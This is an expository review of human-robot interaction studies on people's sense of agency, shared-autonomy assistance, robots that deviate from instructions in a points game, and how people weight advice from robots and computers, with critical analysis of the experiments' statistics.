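Bobby lowered control ratings without having a body, but a partner's appearance may matter more for time estimates. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* (Sahaï, Caspar and colleagues, 2023), 28 people did a task with another person, a full humanoid robot or a servomotor, a small motor that can move to a set position.

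Sahaï and colleagues used a shared version of the Simon task. Normally, a person doing this task presses a left button for one colour and a right button for another, and is slower when a colour appears on the opposite side from its button. The slowdown mostly disappears if the person responds to only one colour, but returns when a partner responds to the other, which suggests that people keep the partner's job in mind as well as their own. The researchers also asked participants to estimate the delay between each action and its effect.

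By this implicit measure, participants' sense of agency was much weaker with the servomotor than with the human partner, both for their own actions and for their partner's. It was stronger with the humanoid than with the servomotor, but this comparison doesn't show whether people responded to the humanoid's face, its movements or what they assumed about its mind.

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that human-like traits don't significantly change binding. But Sahaï and colleagues summarize it as showing that the humanoid strengthened the sense of agency compared with the servomotor.

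The shared Simon task also gives a reason for caution about the word "intentional". In an older experiment, people showed the slowdown beside a robot they believed was making its own decisions, but not beside an identical one they believed was following signals from the computer running the task. *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality, of the alternative action* suggests instead that people in the second case saw the computer as the source of the action and the robot as just the thing that moved. The same doubt applies to the air pump, which had no intentions but also took no action, since it affected the game only by breaking down. A machine that actively stopped the balloon without appearing to have goals would be a better test of whether intention matters.

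### When "we" did it

Studies of joint agency often compare people's estimates of the delay between action and outcome for their own actions and for their partner's. If the delay seems equally short for both, researchers infer that the person feels agency over what the two do together. This measures a feeling of "we" only indirectly, and all the doubts about intentional binding apply to it.

In *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) measured behaviour and brain activity in people who worked with the robot iCub. People showed a sense of joint agency when the researchers had presented iCub as an intentional agent, but not when they had presented it as a mechanical device. The brain recordings suggested that people predicted the effects of the "intentional" robot's actions about as accurately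 as the effects of their own.

*Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues in the sense of joint agency* (Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a similar experiment. Participants shared a task with another person and with a humanoid robot. A person always controlled the robot, so it moved with human timing, but participants were told this in only one of the two robot sessions. In the other, they were told it was pre-programmed. In every session, their time estimates didn't differ between their own and their partner's actions, and neither did their brain activity before each action or in response to its effect. The researchers took this as a sign of joint agency, whatever people believed about the robot.

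The two results are compatible if beliefs matter mainly when the robot's movements are ambiguous. Cue integration would predict this, because reliable evidence from movement should outweigh a belief about who is in control. But calling the robot "pre-programmed" may also have been a weaker manipulation than presenting it as a mechanical device, since Navare and colleagues didn't otherwise try to change how intentional it seemed. The 2026 experiment can't show that the human timing was responsible, because it didn't include a robot that moved mechanically. The absence of a difference also may not be evidence of joint agency, because a measure too noisy to detect a difference would give the same result.

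The human-controlled robot may not have fully replaced a person. In an exploratory analysis, Navare and colleagues found brain activity suggesting that people disengaged from the shared action earlier with the robot than with a human partner.

### Watching a robot press the key

A person can feel vicarious agency just by watching a robot, without sharing a task with it. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) found this for the actions of iCub. Cozmo looks much less like a person, but in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues (2025) found that a short game could affect whether people felt vicarious agency for its actions.

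In the second experiment, 112 people first played "keep-away" with the robot Cozmo. They slid a cube towards it and tried to pull the cube back before Cozmo could tap it. For half of them, Cozmo seemed to play by itself and looked cheerful or disappointed after each turn. The other half could see the experimenter operating it. Everyone then watched Cozmo press a key that produced a sound, and reproduced the delay between the key press and the sound.

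People who had played with the seemingly independent Cozmo showed binding for its key presses. To the others, the delay after Cozmo's press seemed as long as the delay between two computer-generated tones. Pascolini and colleagues conclude that people bind a robot's action to its effect only when they see the robot as a social actor.

The second group could also see the experimenter working the controls during the timing task, which may have distracted them or made Cozmo seem like a tool. Still, their attributing the action to the experimenter would not easily explain the missing binding. When they watched the experimenter press the key by hand, they showed as much binding as when they pressed it themselves. If binding only required an obvious cause, a person pressing the key through a robot should have been enough.

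### When the partner holds the same cursor

In these tasks each partner acts separately, by pressing a key or tapping a cube. Woolford and Suzuki studied what happens when two partners make the same movement together. They tested 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm, used it to steer a cursor to one of two virtual buttons on a screen, and pressed the button. A tone followed 300, 500 or 700 ms later, and the student estimated the delay.

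In one condition, the student controlled the cursor alone. In another, the cursor sat halfway between the arms the two students held, and each arm pulled its holder towards the cursor, so the students could feel each other's movements. In a third, the partner was a program that picked a button at random and kept to that choice. The motors then pulled the student's hand to that button and through the press, leaving the student only a little control over the path.

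At the end of the session, students rated from −3 to +3 how strongly they agreed that they had been pressing the button intentionally. The average rating was 2.6 when they acted alone, 0.2 with a human partner and −2.2 with the computer. But their average time estimates did not differ significantly between these conditions (495, 518 and 488 ms, respectively).

People judged the delays less precisely with a human partner than alone, which the averages don't show. With a partner, they overestimated the shortest delay by 87 ms and underestimated the longest by 39 ms, so their answers were closer to the middle of the range. Alone, they were within about 20 ms at every delay. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that sharing the movement made people less sure exactly when the press happened.

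The pattern was clearer among people with human partners. About half felt that they had pressed the button intentionally. Relative to their own solo trials, their estimates were 0.82 standard deviations shorter than those of the people who didn't feel this way. Movement recordings showed that most pairs had settled into a leader and a follower, although nobody had assigned these roles. Leaders usually reported more agency than followers and gave shorter estimates.

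Woolford and Suzuki think that binding depends on how well people can predict when the press will happen. A leader knows when it's coming because they are driving the movement, while a follower has to react. The computer took away nearly all of the student's control, but it moved so smoothly that the student could still predict the press. This would explain why binding remained even after the feeling of acting intentionally was lost. The experiment didn't vary predictability separately from control, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

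Predictability might also help explain an older disagreement. In a 2011 experiment, Obhi and Hall found binding when people worked with a person but not with a computer. In 2019, Grynszpan and colleagues found more binding with a human than with a robot when the partners were physically connected, even though participants believed the robot was a person. That robot sometimes led and sometimes gave way, and Woolford and Suzuki suggest this made its timing harder to predict than their own program's. But the explanation fits Bobby less well, because people had more binding with an unpredictable partner than when they worked alone.

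The control ratings are more consistent. They fell by a few per cent of the scale with Cozmo and Bobby, which left people free to act whenever they wanted. Agreement that the press was intentional also fell, but much further, with the cursor program, which chose the button and moved the person's hand to it. Almost everyone said they hadn't pressed it intentionally.

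## What happens to felt control when a robot takes over decisions or movements

Unlike Cozmo and Bobby, some machines act on a person's behalf, either by choosing what to do or by altering the person's movements as they happen. People usually feel less in control as the machine takes over more of the task, but some kinds of help make them feel more in control.

### An autopilot that takes over in steps

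An early experiment on this question used an autopilot instead of a robot. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people from the French aerospace lab supervise a simulated aircraft. None had any particular expertise in controlling one. When another plane appeared on the flight path, the computer always flagged it. To avoid it, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The computer took over these steps one at a time:

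| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the command. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

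With each extra step of automation, people's estimates of the delay got longer and their ratings of control fell. At the first three levels they pressed the same button and waited through the same delays, so the press can't explain the differences between those levels. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and setting the heading both contribute to the sense of agency. If so, the sense of agency depends on more than comparing the expected result with the actual one.

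However, automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay. Estimates and ratings were closely related across the four levels (average correlation −0.84), but both changed steadily with automation, so they would have correlated even if they measured different things. Wen and colleagues point out that people who notice several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. Having four conditions and a four-point scale makes that especially easy. Turning a scroll wheel also kept people busier than waiting for the computer, which might have affected how long the delay afterwards seemed.

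### How shared autonomy works

With the autopilot, either the person or the computer carried out each step. In shared autonomy, both steer at the same time. Someone might use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a cup while the robot corrects their aim. A typical system repeats these steps throughout the movement:

1. The person moves the joystick, which gives a direction and a speed for the robot's hand.
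2. The robot guesses which object the person is trying to reach.
3. It works out its own command, such as moving in a straight line towards that object.
4. It blends the two commands, and the hand moves accordingly.

The blending uses a simple formula:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

When α is 0, the person steers alone, and when it is 1, the robot does. Many systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. Suppose the person pushes straight ahead, but the robot's target is directly to the left. If the two commands are equally strong, the hand moves about 18 degrees left of straight ahead when α is 0.25, and 45 degrees left when α is 0.5. In these systems, a wrong guess pulls the hand furthest off course when the robot is most confident.

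### Better grasps, less control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm to a small can of tomato paste. The researchers gave the robot the can's position, so it didn't have to guess the goal. Participants made five pairs of grasps without knowing the value of α. For the second grasp of each pair, α was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Even when α was 1 and the robot alone chose the arm's direction, the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, which also set its speed.

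After each pair, participants thought back to the second grasp and rated on a five-point scale whether the arm had obeyed their will, whether they had controlled it, whether it had moved as they intended and whether they had caused its movement. All four ratings fell as α rose, with most of the drop between 0.25 and 0.75. Ratings differed reliably between 0.25 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 0.75, but not between 0 and 0.25 or 0.75 and 1.

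More assistance also shortened the hand's path, which was the measure of performance. Across the rated grasps, people gave higher agency ratings when the path was longer and therefore worse, with a correlation of 0.52. This correlation doesn't show that steering badly makes people feel in control, because the level of assistance affected both the path and the ratings. The analysis also treated five grasps by each person as if they came from different people. On some heavily assisted grasps, the hand took a nearly direct path and people still rated their agency above the neutral point.

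Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could track felt control by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm takes. Larger angles went with lower ratings, as the comparator model would predict. But the angle also depends on α, so researchers would need to check whether it still predicts ratings when α is held constant.

In the second part of the study, people used a dial to set the level of assistance, α, themselves while grasping a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average α was about 0.5 on 54% of the 192 grasps, about 1 (full assistance) on 20% and 0 (no assistance) on only 5%. The dial started at 0.5, and on two thirds of grasps people didn't change it during the task, so the popularity of the middle setting may mean little. Still, full assistance was about four times as common as none, so some people seem quite willing to give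 up control.

People who depend on such an arm every day may feel differently. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who were more satisfied on average when steering a robot manually, even though full autonomy took significantly less effort. The loss of agency also occurs with other kinds of robots. Woźniak's *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* describes an experiment in which people remotely controlled a humanoid robot. The robot's assistance made them more efficient, but the more it did by itself, the less responsible they felt for the outcome.

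### When assistance raises felt control

Assistance doesn't always weaken the sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. They reported more control when the computer reduced their errors by a third than when they steered alone, and less control when it made their errors two thirds larger. Another 30 people felt no less in control with the computer removing 90% of their errors than when steering alone, but their ratings were lower at 95%.

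Reducing the distance between the cursor and the target by a third is the same as blending their positions with an α of one third. The robot arm's system used the same arithmetic but blended directions instead of positions. Yet people felt less control over the arm at an α of 0.5 and no less control over the cursor at 0.9.

One likely reason is that people using the cursor couldn't see what it would have done without help. They wanted it in the centre of the bar, and it was roughly there. People using the arm could see it veer away from the direction they were pushing. The cursor also had only one correct position at any moment, while there are many sensible routes to a can, so people could prefer a different route from the one the robot took even though they wanted to reach the same can.

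People using the cursor also didn't know about the assistance, but that probably isn't the main reason. In an earlier experiment, assistance that improved performance raised felt control even after researchers told participants about it.

Felt control can rise even when a person's action has no effect on the outcome. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked people to press a key to brake a moving circle. Participants knew that the circle would sometimes stop by itself, which it did on 86% of trials. On those trials, they felt more control over the stop if the circle flashed white when they pressed the key.

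### Control over a household robot

A person can also control a robot by deciding in advance how it should behave. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine four versions of the same household robot. For each version, they answered six questions about matters such as control, decision-making and responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 5. A statistical model of their answers predicted these averages:

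| Version of the robot | Predicted agency rating |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then acts alone | 2.5 |
| It acts alone on the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

People expected to feel little control over a robot that a stranger steered remotely, and about as little over one that acted alone on the manufacturer's program. Among people who trusted the operator, the predicted rating for the remotely steered robot rose to 2.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that letting users program a robot can preserve much of their sense of agency.

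That may be right, but the robot that learned from the user had other advantages over the one running the manufacturer's program. Users could take over from it with a controller if they didn't like what it was doing. The manufacturer's version could start chores without being asked. It's unclear how much of the difference came from programming the robot and how much from being able to overrule it or choose its tasks. Participants also imagined these robots rather than using them, and all 21 were between 18 and 34.

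The participants then ranked the robots for eight household tasks, but the researchers excluded two tasks from the analysis because people had found them confusing. Participants mostly preferred the two autonomous versions for watering plants and fetching the mail, but most often wanted to steer the robot themselves for feeding a dog or playing board games with an ill mother. One participant who would have accepted a hired operator for the dog compared it to "hiring a pet sitter".

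When the task was making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, people overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous version last. They wanted the most control for tasks where a mistake would be most serious. But people can perform worse when they steer without help, as the robot arm shows, and some of Yang and colleagues' participants gave a lower rank to the robot they would steer because they doubted their ability to control it.

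### Robots that disobey

A robot can also receive a clear instruction and do something else. Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, ran four online experiments in which people told a robot avatar which box to collect. Each box was worth a certain number of points. In the first two experiments, people played with four robots:

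- The full-control robot always did what the person asked.
- The same-outcome robot sometimes disobeyed but got the same result.
- The helpful robot sometimes disobeyed to get the person a better result.
- The random robot acted unpredictably, so some of its choices were presumably worse than the request.

The last two experiments left out the full-control and random robots. They kept the same-outcome robot and used two helpful ones, one that disobeyed to win extra points and one that disobeyed to avoid losses. In all four experiments, people finished the task and then played a trust game that measured how much they trusted each robot.

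In the first two experiments, people felt more in control with the same-outcome robot than with the helpful one, but in the last two they felt more in control with the helpful robots. Woźniak and colleagues think the difference depends on which other robots people encountered.

Suppose someone asks for a box worth 10 points. The same-outcome robot brings a different box worth 10, and the helpful robot brings one worth 15. If the person has also played with a robot that always obeys and one that acts at random, they may judge their control by whether they got what they asked for. They would then feel more control with the same-outcome robot, because it brought the 10 points they requested. If every robot disobeys, they may pay more attention to whether the disobedience benefits them, and so feel more control with the helpful robot.

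This explanation is plausible, but the last two experiments also separated winning points from avoiding losses, so the other robots weren't the only thing that changed. A more direct test would give two groups the same helpful and same-outcome robots, and let only one group also play with the full-control and random robots.

Woźniak and colleagues report that trust was unrelated to perceived control. People generally trusted helpful robots more than same-outcome ones, except when the robot was unreliable at avoiding losses. A person could feel that a robot had taken a decision away from them and still trust it because it had chosen well.

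*Supplementary Materials S3* (2026), which accompanies the article, mostly supports this. It reports 14 correlations between felt control and trust, one for each robot in each experiment. They range from −0.06 to 0.46, and only two are significant, both for the same-outcome robot. But 11 are positive, and the average of all 14 is about 0.16. The p-values imply about 40 people per experiment, too few to detect a weak relationship reliably. Felt control may have been slightly related to trust, but it did not predict well how much people trusted a robot.

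In the first two experiments, which measured both joint agency and control, trust was more closely related to joint agency (average correlation 0.31) than to control (0.14). With the helpful robot, people's ratings of joint agency clustered around two levels, as did their ratings of how cooperative the robot was, which suggests that only some of them saw its disobedience as teamwork.

### Which part of control matters most?

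Together, these experiments suggest that making a movement matters less to felt control than choosing its goal or how to reach it, although none of them separately varied who did each. People kept their sense of control over the cursor when the computer removed 90% of their errors, but lost some of it when the computer did nearly everything. People using the robot arm still had to work the joystick, but felt much less control once the robot was choosing most of the route.

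Research on orders also suggests that making a movement isn't enough to feel fully in control of it. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, replicated an earlier finding that people perceive a longer gap between their action and its result when they act under orders than when they choose freely, even though they still perform the action themselves.

People can feel less control even when they choose the goal. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. Someone who tells a robot to fetch a cup and then watches it work may also feel less agency.

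It's harder to say whether the goal matters more to felt control than the means. In the aircraft task, the goal was always to avoid a collision and the heading was the means, and people felt less control when they couldn't choose the heading. Woźniak and colleagues came closest to comparing the two, since their same-outcome robot changed only how people got their points, while their helpful robot changed how many they got. Their experiments gave opposite results.

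The best explanation may be that people feel in control when events match what they had in mind, whether that was a goal or a detailed plan. Wen and colleagues suggest something similar for partly automated cars, where feeling in control may depend more on whether the car moves as the driver intended than on whether its movement matches detailed sensory predictions. Someone who just wants a robot arm to reach a can may not care which way the arm goes, but someone who planned to lift the arm over a glass of water will notice if it heads straight for the can, even if it misses the glass.

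## How a robot's suggestion is weighed in a decision

A robot can also influence a decision without taking over any part of it. In the cube task, iCub only looked towards a bar, and people could still put the cube in either bin. They could make a mistake by giving that look too much weight or too little. To tell which, researchers need to know how far people shifted towards the suggestion and how far they should have.

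### How far people move

When the answer is a number, the weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. For example, if someone guesses that a shelf is 200 cm away, a robot estimates 230 cm, and they settle on 209 cm, they have moved 9 of a possible 30 cm, so the weight is 0.3. Ignoring the robot would give a weight of 0, and copying it would give 1.

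The score is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, because keeping that answer and copying the advice are then the same. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, excluded the 2.33% of answers where this happened. Averages can also mislead, because someone who ignores a robot seven times out of ten and copies it the other three has the same average score, 0.3, as someone who always moves three tenths of the way toward its advice.

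Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. The average weight people gave to advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. All three averages are below 0.5, which means people gave more weight to their own answers than to the advice. Psychologists call this preference egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two possible reasons for it. People may stay too close to their first answer, and they know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's.

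### How far they should move

Moving half the distance is a common benchmark, but it is ideal only when the person and the adviser are equally accurate. If one is more precise, the final answer should be closer to theirs:

ideal weight = person's variance / (person's variance + robot's variance)

This is inverse-variance weighting, the same rule used in cue integration to combine sight and touch. If the person's guesses about the shelf have a standard deviation of 10 cm and the robot's have one of 5 cm, the variances are 100 and 25. The ideal weight on the robot's suggestion is then 100/125, or 0.8, and the best final answer is 224 cm.

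The rule comes from finding the weight, w, that makes the variance of the final answer as small as possible:

variance of final answer = (1 − w)² × person's variance + w² × robot's variance

| Weight given to the robot | Standard deviation of the final answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring it) | 10.0 cm |
| 0.3 | 7.2 cm |
| 0.5 | 5.6 cm |
| 0.8 (ideal) | 4.5 cm |
| 1 (copying it) | 5.0 cm |

Someone who gives this robot a weight of 0.3 is under-weighting its advice: they do better than they would alone but worse than if they had copied it. If the robot is instead less precise than the person, with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the person's 5 cm, the ideal weight falls to 0.2. Someone who then moves halfway toward the robot's suggestion has a standard deviation of 5.6 cm, which is worse than ignoring the robot. In general, advice does more harm than good once its weight is more than twice the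 ideal.

The same weight can be too low for one robot and too high for another. A weight of 0.48 is too low for an expert whose standard deviation is half the person's. A weight of 0.32 is too high for a novice whose standard deviation is three times the person's, because the ideal weight is then 0.1. People in the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled may have made both mistakes, because their weights varied so little with the adviser's apparent quality.

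The formula assumes that neither the person nor the robot is biased and that their errors are unrelated. If poor lighting tends to push both guesses in the same direction, the second opinion adds less. In the original shelf example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would make the ideal weight on the robot's guess 1, because the person's guess would add nothing to it.

When there are only two options, people can't move part of the way toward the robot's suggestion, but they can combine its evidence with their own by multiplying odds. If a robot is right 80% of the time, its look gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the option it looks at. Suppose someone is 65% sure that a cube belongs in the left-hand bin, which is odds of about 1.9 to 1, and the robot looks at the right-hand bin. The right-hand bin is now the better choice, at odds of about 2.2 to 1. Someone who knows the robot's record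 should follow its suggestion whenever they are less than 80% sure of the opposite answer, and should ignore a robot that is right only half the time.

### Sorting cubes with iCub

Perez-Osorio and colleagues had 24 people sort cubes with the robot that was right 80% of the time and 25 with the one that was right half the time. Each person sorted 120 cubes. While the person held down a start button, the bars appeared and iCub looked down for 2.5 seconds, then at the person for 1.8 seconds, before turning towards one of the bars. People gained two points for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one. They saw after every cube whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust the robot.

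| Cubes | Robot | Errors when it looked the right way | Errors when it looked the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Right 80% of the time | 16% | 31% |
| Hard | Right 50% of the time | 20% | 22% |
| Easy | Right 80% of the time | 3% | 4% |
| Easy | Right 50% of the time | 4% | 5% |

Where the robot looked made a significant difference only on hard cubes, and only with the robot that was right 80% of the time. People didn't follow that robot blindly, because they got only 3 or 4% of the easy cubes wrong and would otherwise have got 20% wrong.

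Perez-Osorio and colleagues call the extra errors people made when the robot looked the wrong way a "cost of reliance", since a wrong look can mislead only someone who is paying attention to it. This cost is better established than the benefit of following a correct look. On hard cubes, the two groups' error rates differed significantly when the robot looked the wrong way (31% against 22%), but not when it looked the right way (16% against 20%).

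Wrong looks might also have drawn people's attention to the wrong bar without people taking them as advice. The researchers' second experiment shows that iCub's gaze can draw attention in this way. Thirty-nine people identified a letter that appeared under one of two bottles after iCub had looked at one of them. The look did not predict where the letter would appear, but after a neutral sentence about the weather, people still responded 23 ms faster when it appeared under the bottle iCub had looked at. After a request such as "something to drink", this advantage was about 40 ms if iCub had looked at the requested bottle, but there was no reliable advantage if it had looked at the other one.

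Automatic shifts of attention probably can't explain the sorting errors by themselves, because the 50% robot made the same movements and had no reliable effect when it looked the wrong way. But people may pay closer attention to a robot that is usually right, and the sorting task didn't measure attention separately from the decision.

### Was following iCub a mistake?

The figures for wrong looks alone make the reliable robot seem harmful, but it looked the wrong way on only a fifth of trials. Weighting the error rates by how often each kind of look occurred gives the overall rate on hard cubes:

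- With the 80% robot: 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 31% = 19%
- With the 50% robot: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 22% = 21%
- Always following the 80% robot: 20%

People with the reliable robot did slightly better than the other group and slightly better than if they had always followed it, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant difference between the groups in overall errors, but their comparison gave right and wrong looks equal weight. Averaging the error rates of 16% and 31% in this way gives 23.5%, which makes the reliable robot look worse than the random one.

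Some of the errors fit the definition of over-reliance as following wrong advice when one could have done better. The group with the random robot got more of these hard cubes right, so at least some people with the reliable robot probably could have too. But nobody recorded which answer people would have given before the robot looked, so it isn't clear how many gave up a correct one. People saw the bars for more than four seconds before iCub began to turn, which would have been enough time to ask for a first answer.

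Compared with the ideal, people may even have relied on the robot too little. Suppose that people working alone would get 79% of hard cubes right, as the group with the random robot did, and that they are surer of some answers than others. In a simple signal-detection model, someone who follows the 80% robot only when they are less than 80% sure of the opposite answer makes these errors:

| Hard cubes | Robot looks the right way | Robot looks the wrong way | Overall |
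|---|---|---|---|
| People with the 80% robot | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Ideal use of the 80% robot | 5% | 52% | 14% |

Wrong looks from the robot would mislead this ideal decision-maker more often than they misled the participants, but correct looks would prevent many more errors. In the same model, the participants' error rates match those of someone who thinks the robot is right only about 60% of the time.

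This rough calculation assumes that people know how sure they should be and know the robot's record from the start, but participants had to learn that record as they went. Error rates on wrong looks also had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so the average may combine people who often followed the robot with others who mostly ignored it. Still, the calculation shows that being misled by a third of a robot's wrong suggestions isn't enough to prove over-reliance. As a group, these participants did about as well as they would have by always following the robot or, judging by the other group, by always ignoring it.

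### Playing on the same team

The sorting task developed from earlier screen-based experiments. In those, people already knew where an object belonged but had to wait for iCub to look left or right before responding. They were slower and made more mistakes when the robot looked the wrong way, according to *Do irrelevant social signals from a robot hinder performance?*, a project page about the series.

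Abubshait, Perez-Osorio and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal interplay between cognitive conflict and attentional markers in social collaboration*, then ran the task with a real robot, iCub. It handed people a coloured cube and looked towards the correct or the incorrect bin. In one group, 23 people shared their score with the robot as a teammate. The other 19 people scored only for themselves, with the robot as a passive partner.

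People were more accurate when the robot iCub looked at the correct bin, and they followed its gaze more when they were on its team. Asked informally about their strategy, they said they had relied on the robot when the task was difficult. Brain recordings showed signs of conflict when the robot looked the wrong way, and a different brain rhythm varied with whether people were on the robot's team.

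People who shared a score with the robot may have followed it more because they expected a teammate to try to help, whereas a robot with no stake in the result might look anywhere. That expectation is reasonable, even though sharing a score doesn't make a robot any better at judging colours. They may also have followed it to be cooperative, whether or not they thought it was right. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask people in both groups how often they expected the robot to be right. If those who shared a score still followed it more when both groups expected the same accuracy, expectations couldn't explain the difference.

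### The same advice from a person, a robot or a computer

People's beliefs about an adviser can change how much weight they give its advice, even when the advice is the same. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, showed this with 75 people who judged short distances on a touchscreen. Two dots flashed one after the other on a line, and each participant touched the line to mark off the same distance again. Participants then saw a partner's answer and chose a final position anywhere between their own answer and the partner's.

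One program generated all the partners' answers, but a third of the participants believed their partner was another participant, a third the robot iCub and a third a computer. The participants never found out how accurate any of the answers were.

| Supposed partner | Average weight given to its answers | Accuracy rating for oneself | Accuracy rating for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.23 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
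| iCub | 0.35 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Computer | 0.26 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

*Ratings are out of 10.*

People gave significantly more weight to iCub's suggestions than to the person's or the computer's. Zonca and colleagues had predicted this, partly because people in earlier experiments had followed robots that had already made mistakes. But giving a robot more weight than a person isn't necessarily over-reliance. The program's average error was about 10% of the distance, compared with about 20% for the participants. If its errors were typically half as large as theirs, its variance was about a quarter of theirs, and the ideal weight was about 0.8. The people who thought they were working with iCub gave its suggestions less than half that weight.

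Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't have known how good iCub was. Still, they rated it almost as accurate as themselves, which would justify giving its suggestions a weight close to 0.5. They favoured their own judgements more than these ratings justified.

The extra weight given to iCub was largest at the start. Over 66 trials, the estimated weight fell from 0.36 to 0.34 for iCub, but rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for the person and from 0.24 to 0.28 for the computer. First impressions also seemed to matter. Among people whose first answer was far from their partner's, those with iCub gave much more weight to its answers for the rest of the task than those with a person or a computer gave to theirs. When the first answers were close, the three groups didn't differ significantly. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people took a large early disagreement as a sign that the robot was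 worth listening to but a person or a computer wasn't. This would fit a prior belief that robots are precise, although each comparison uses only about half of each group of 25.

The label may not have been the only cause. Before the task, people in the robot group met iCub, which greeted them, followed their faces with its gaze and pointed at its own tablet as if ready to play. People in the other groups didn't meet their partner. The greeting might have made iCub seem more capable, or people might have liked it. The data also came from two studies, so the groups could have differed in other ways, although they were about equally accurate when working alone.

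People who rated the robot or computer as more accurate relative to themselves gave its suggestions more weight, but ratings of the supposed human partner didn't predict the weight people gave that partner's suggestions. Zonca and colleagues think social norms, such as being polite or saving face, also affect how people respond to one another. If so, people may treat a robot's advice more like a reading from a measuring instrument, at least when the robot isn't in the room.

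### When people know how good the adviser is

The participants in 2021 might have given their partner more weight if they had known how accurate it was. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), with 89 people and seven artificial advisers that had no body. On each trial, participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought the dots were drifting, and rated their confidence. They then saw the adviser's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. Answers within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as accurate.

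The researchers built the advisers from each participant's own record. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less accurate. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less confident. Another two differed in whether their confidence was a good guide to when they were right, and the last matched the participant in every respect. Participants spent 54 trials with each adviser.

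In the first experiment, 46 people had to learn about the advisers from the feedback. In the second, the researchers showed another 43 people their own accuracy and confidence, along with the adviser's, before each set of trials. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, so the average weight should have been about 0.5. It was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second.

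Advice still raised average accuracy, from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. When the adviser was about as accurate as the participant, the participant's final answers were better than either's original answers, as they should be when two people make different mistakes. Even the least accurate adviser didn't make people's answers significantly worse.

People fell furthest short of what they could have achieved when they had the best adviser. They improved by 16 points in the first experiment and 17 in the second, but still finished 6 and 4 points below the adviser's own accuracy, so they could have done better by copying it every time.

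Zonca and colleagues built a Bayesian model to find out how much better participants could have done. It calculated the best final answer on each trial from everything the participant could have known. With the most accurate adviser, the model outperformed participants by 12 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. A fixed inverse-variance weight would have been a poor benchmark because it always produces a compromise between the two answers. When the answers point in opposite directions, at least one is badly wrong, and a compromise will probably miss the target too. The model can choose one answer in such cases and blend the two when they are close.

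The model is a demanding standard because nobody can do these calculations in their head, and it ignores the effort of trying. But copying an adviser takes no calculation, and people in the second experiment had read that this one was 20 points more accurate than they were. People in the first experiment estimated afterwards that the best adviser had been about 10 points more accurate than they were. That estimate was too low, but it was still a reason to give the adviser's advice most of the weight.

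People gave more weight to better advisers, but not nearly enough. In the first experiment, a 20-point advantage in accuracy raised the weight people gave an adviser by about 0.06, compared with about 0.17 in the model. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people make two separate errors, first favouring their own answer and then adjusting too little for what they know about the adviser. The second error could lead someone to under-weight an excellent robot and over-weight a terrible one, although the main problem in this experiment was under-weighting.

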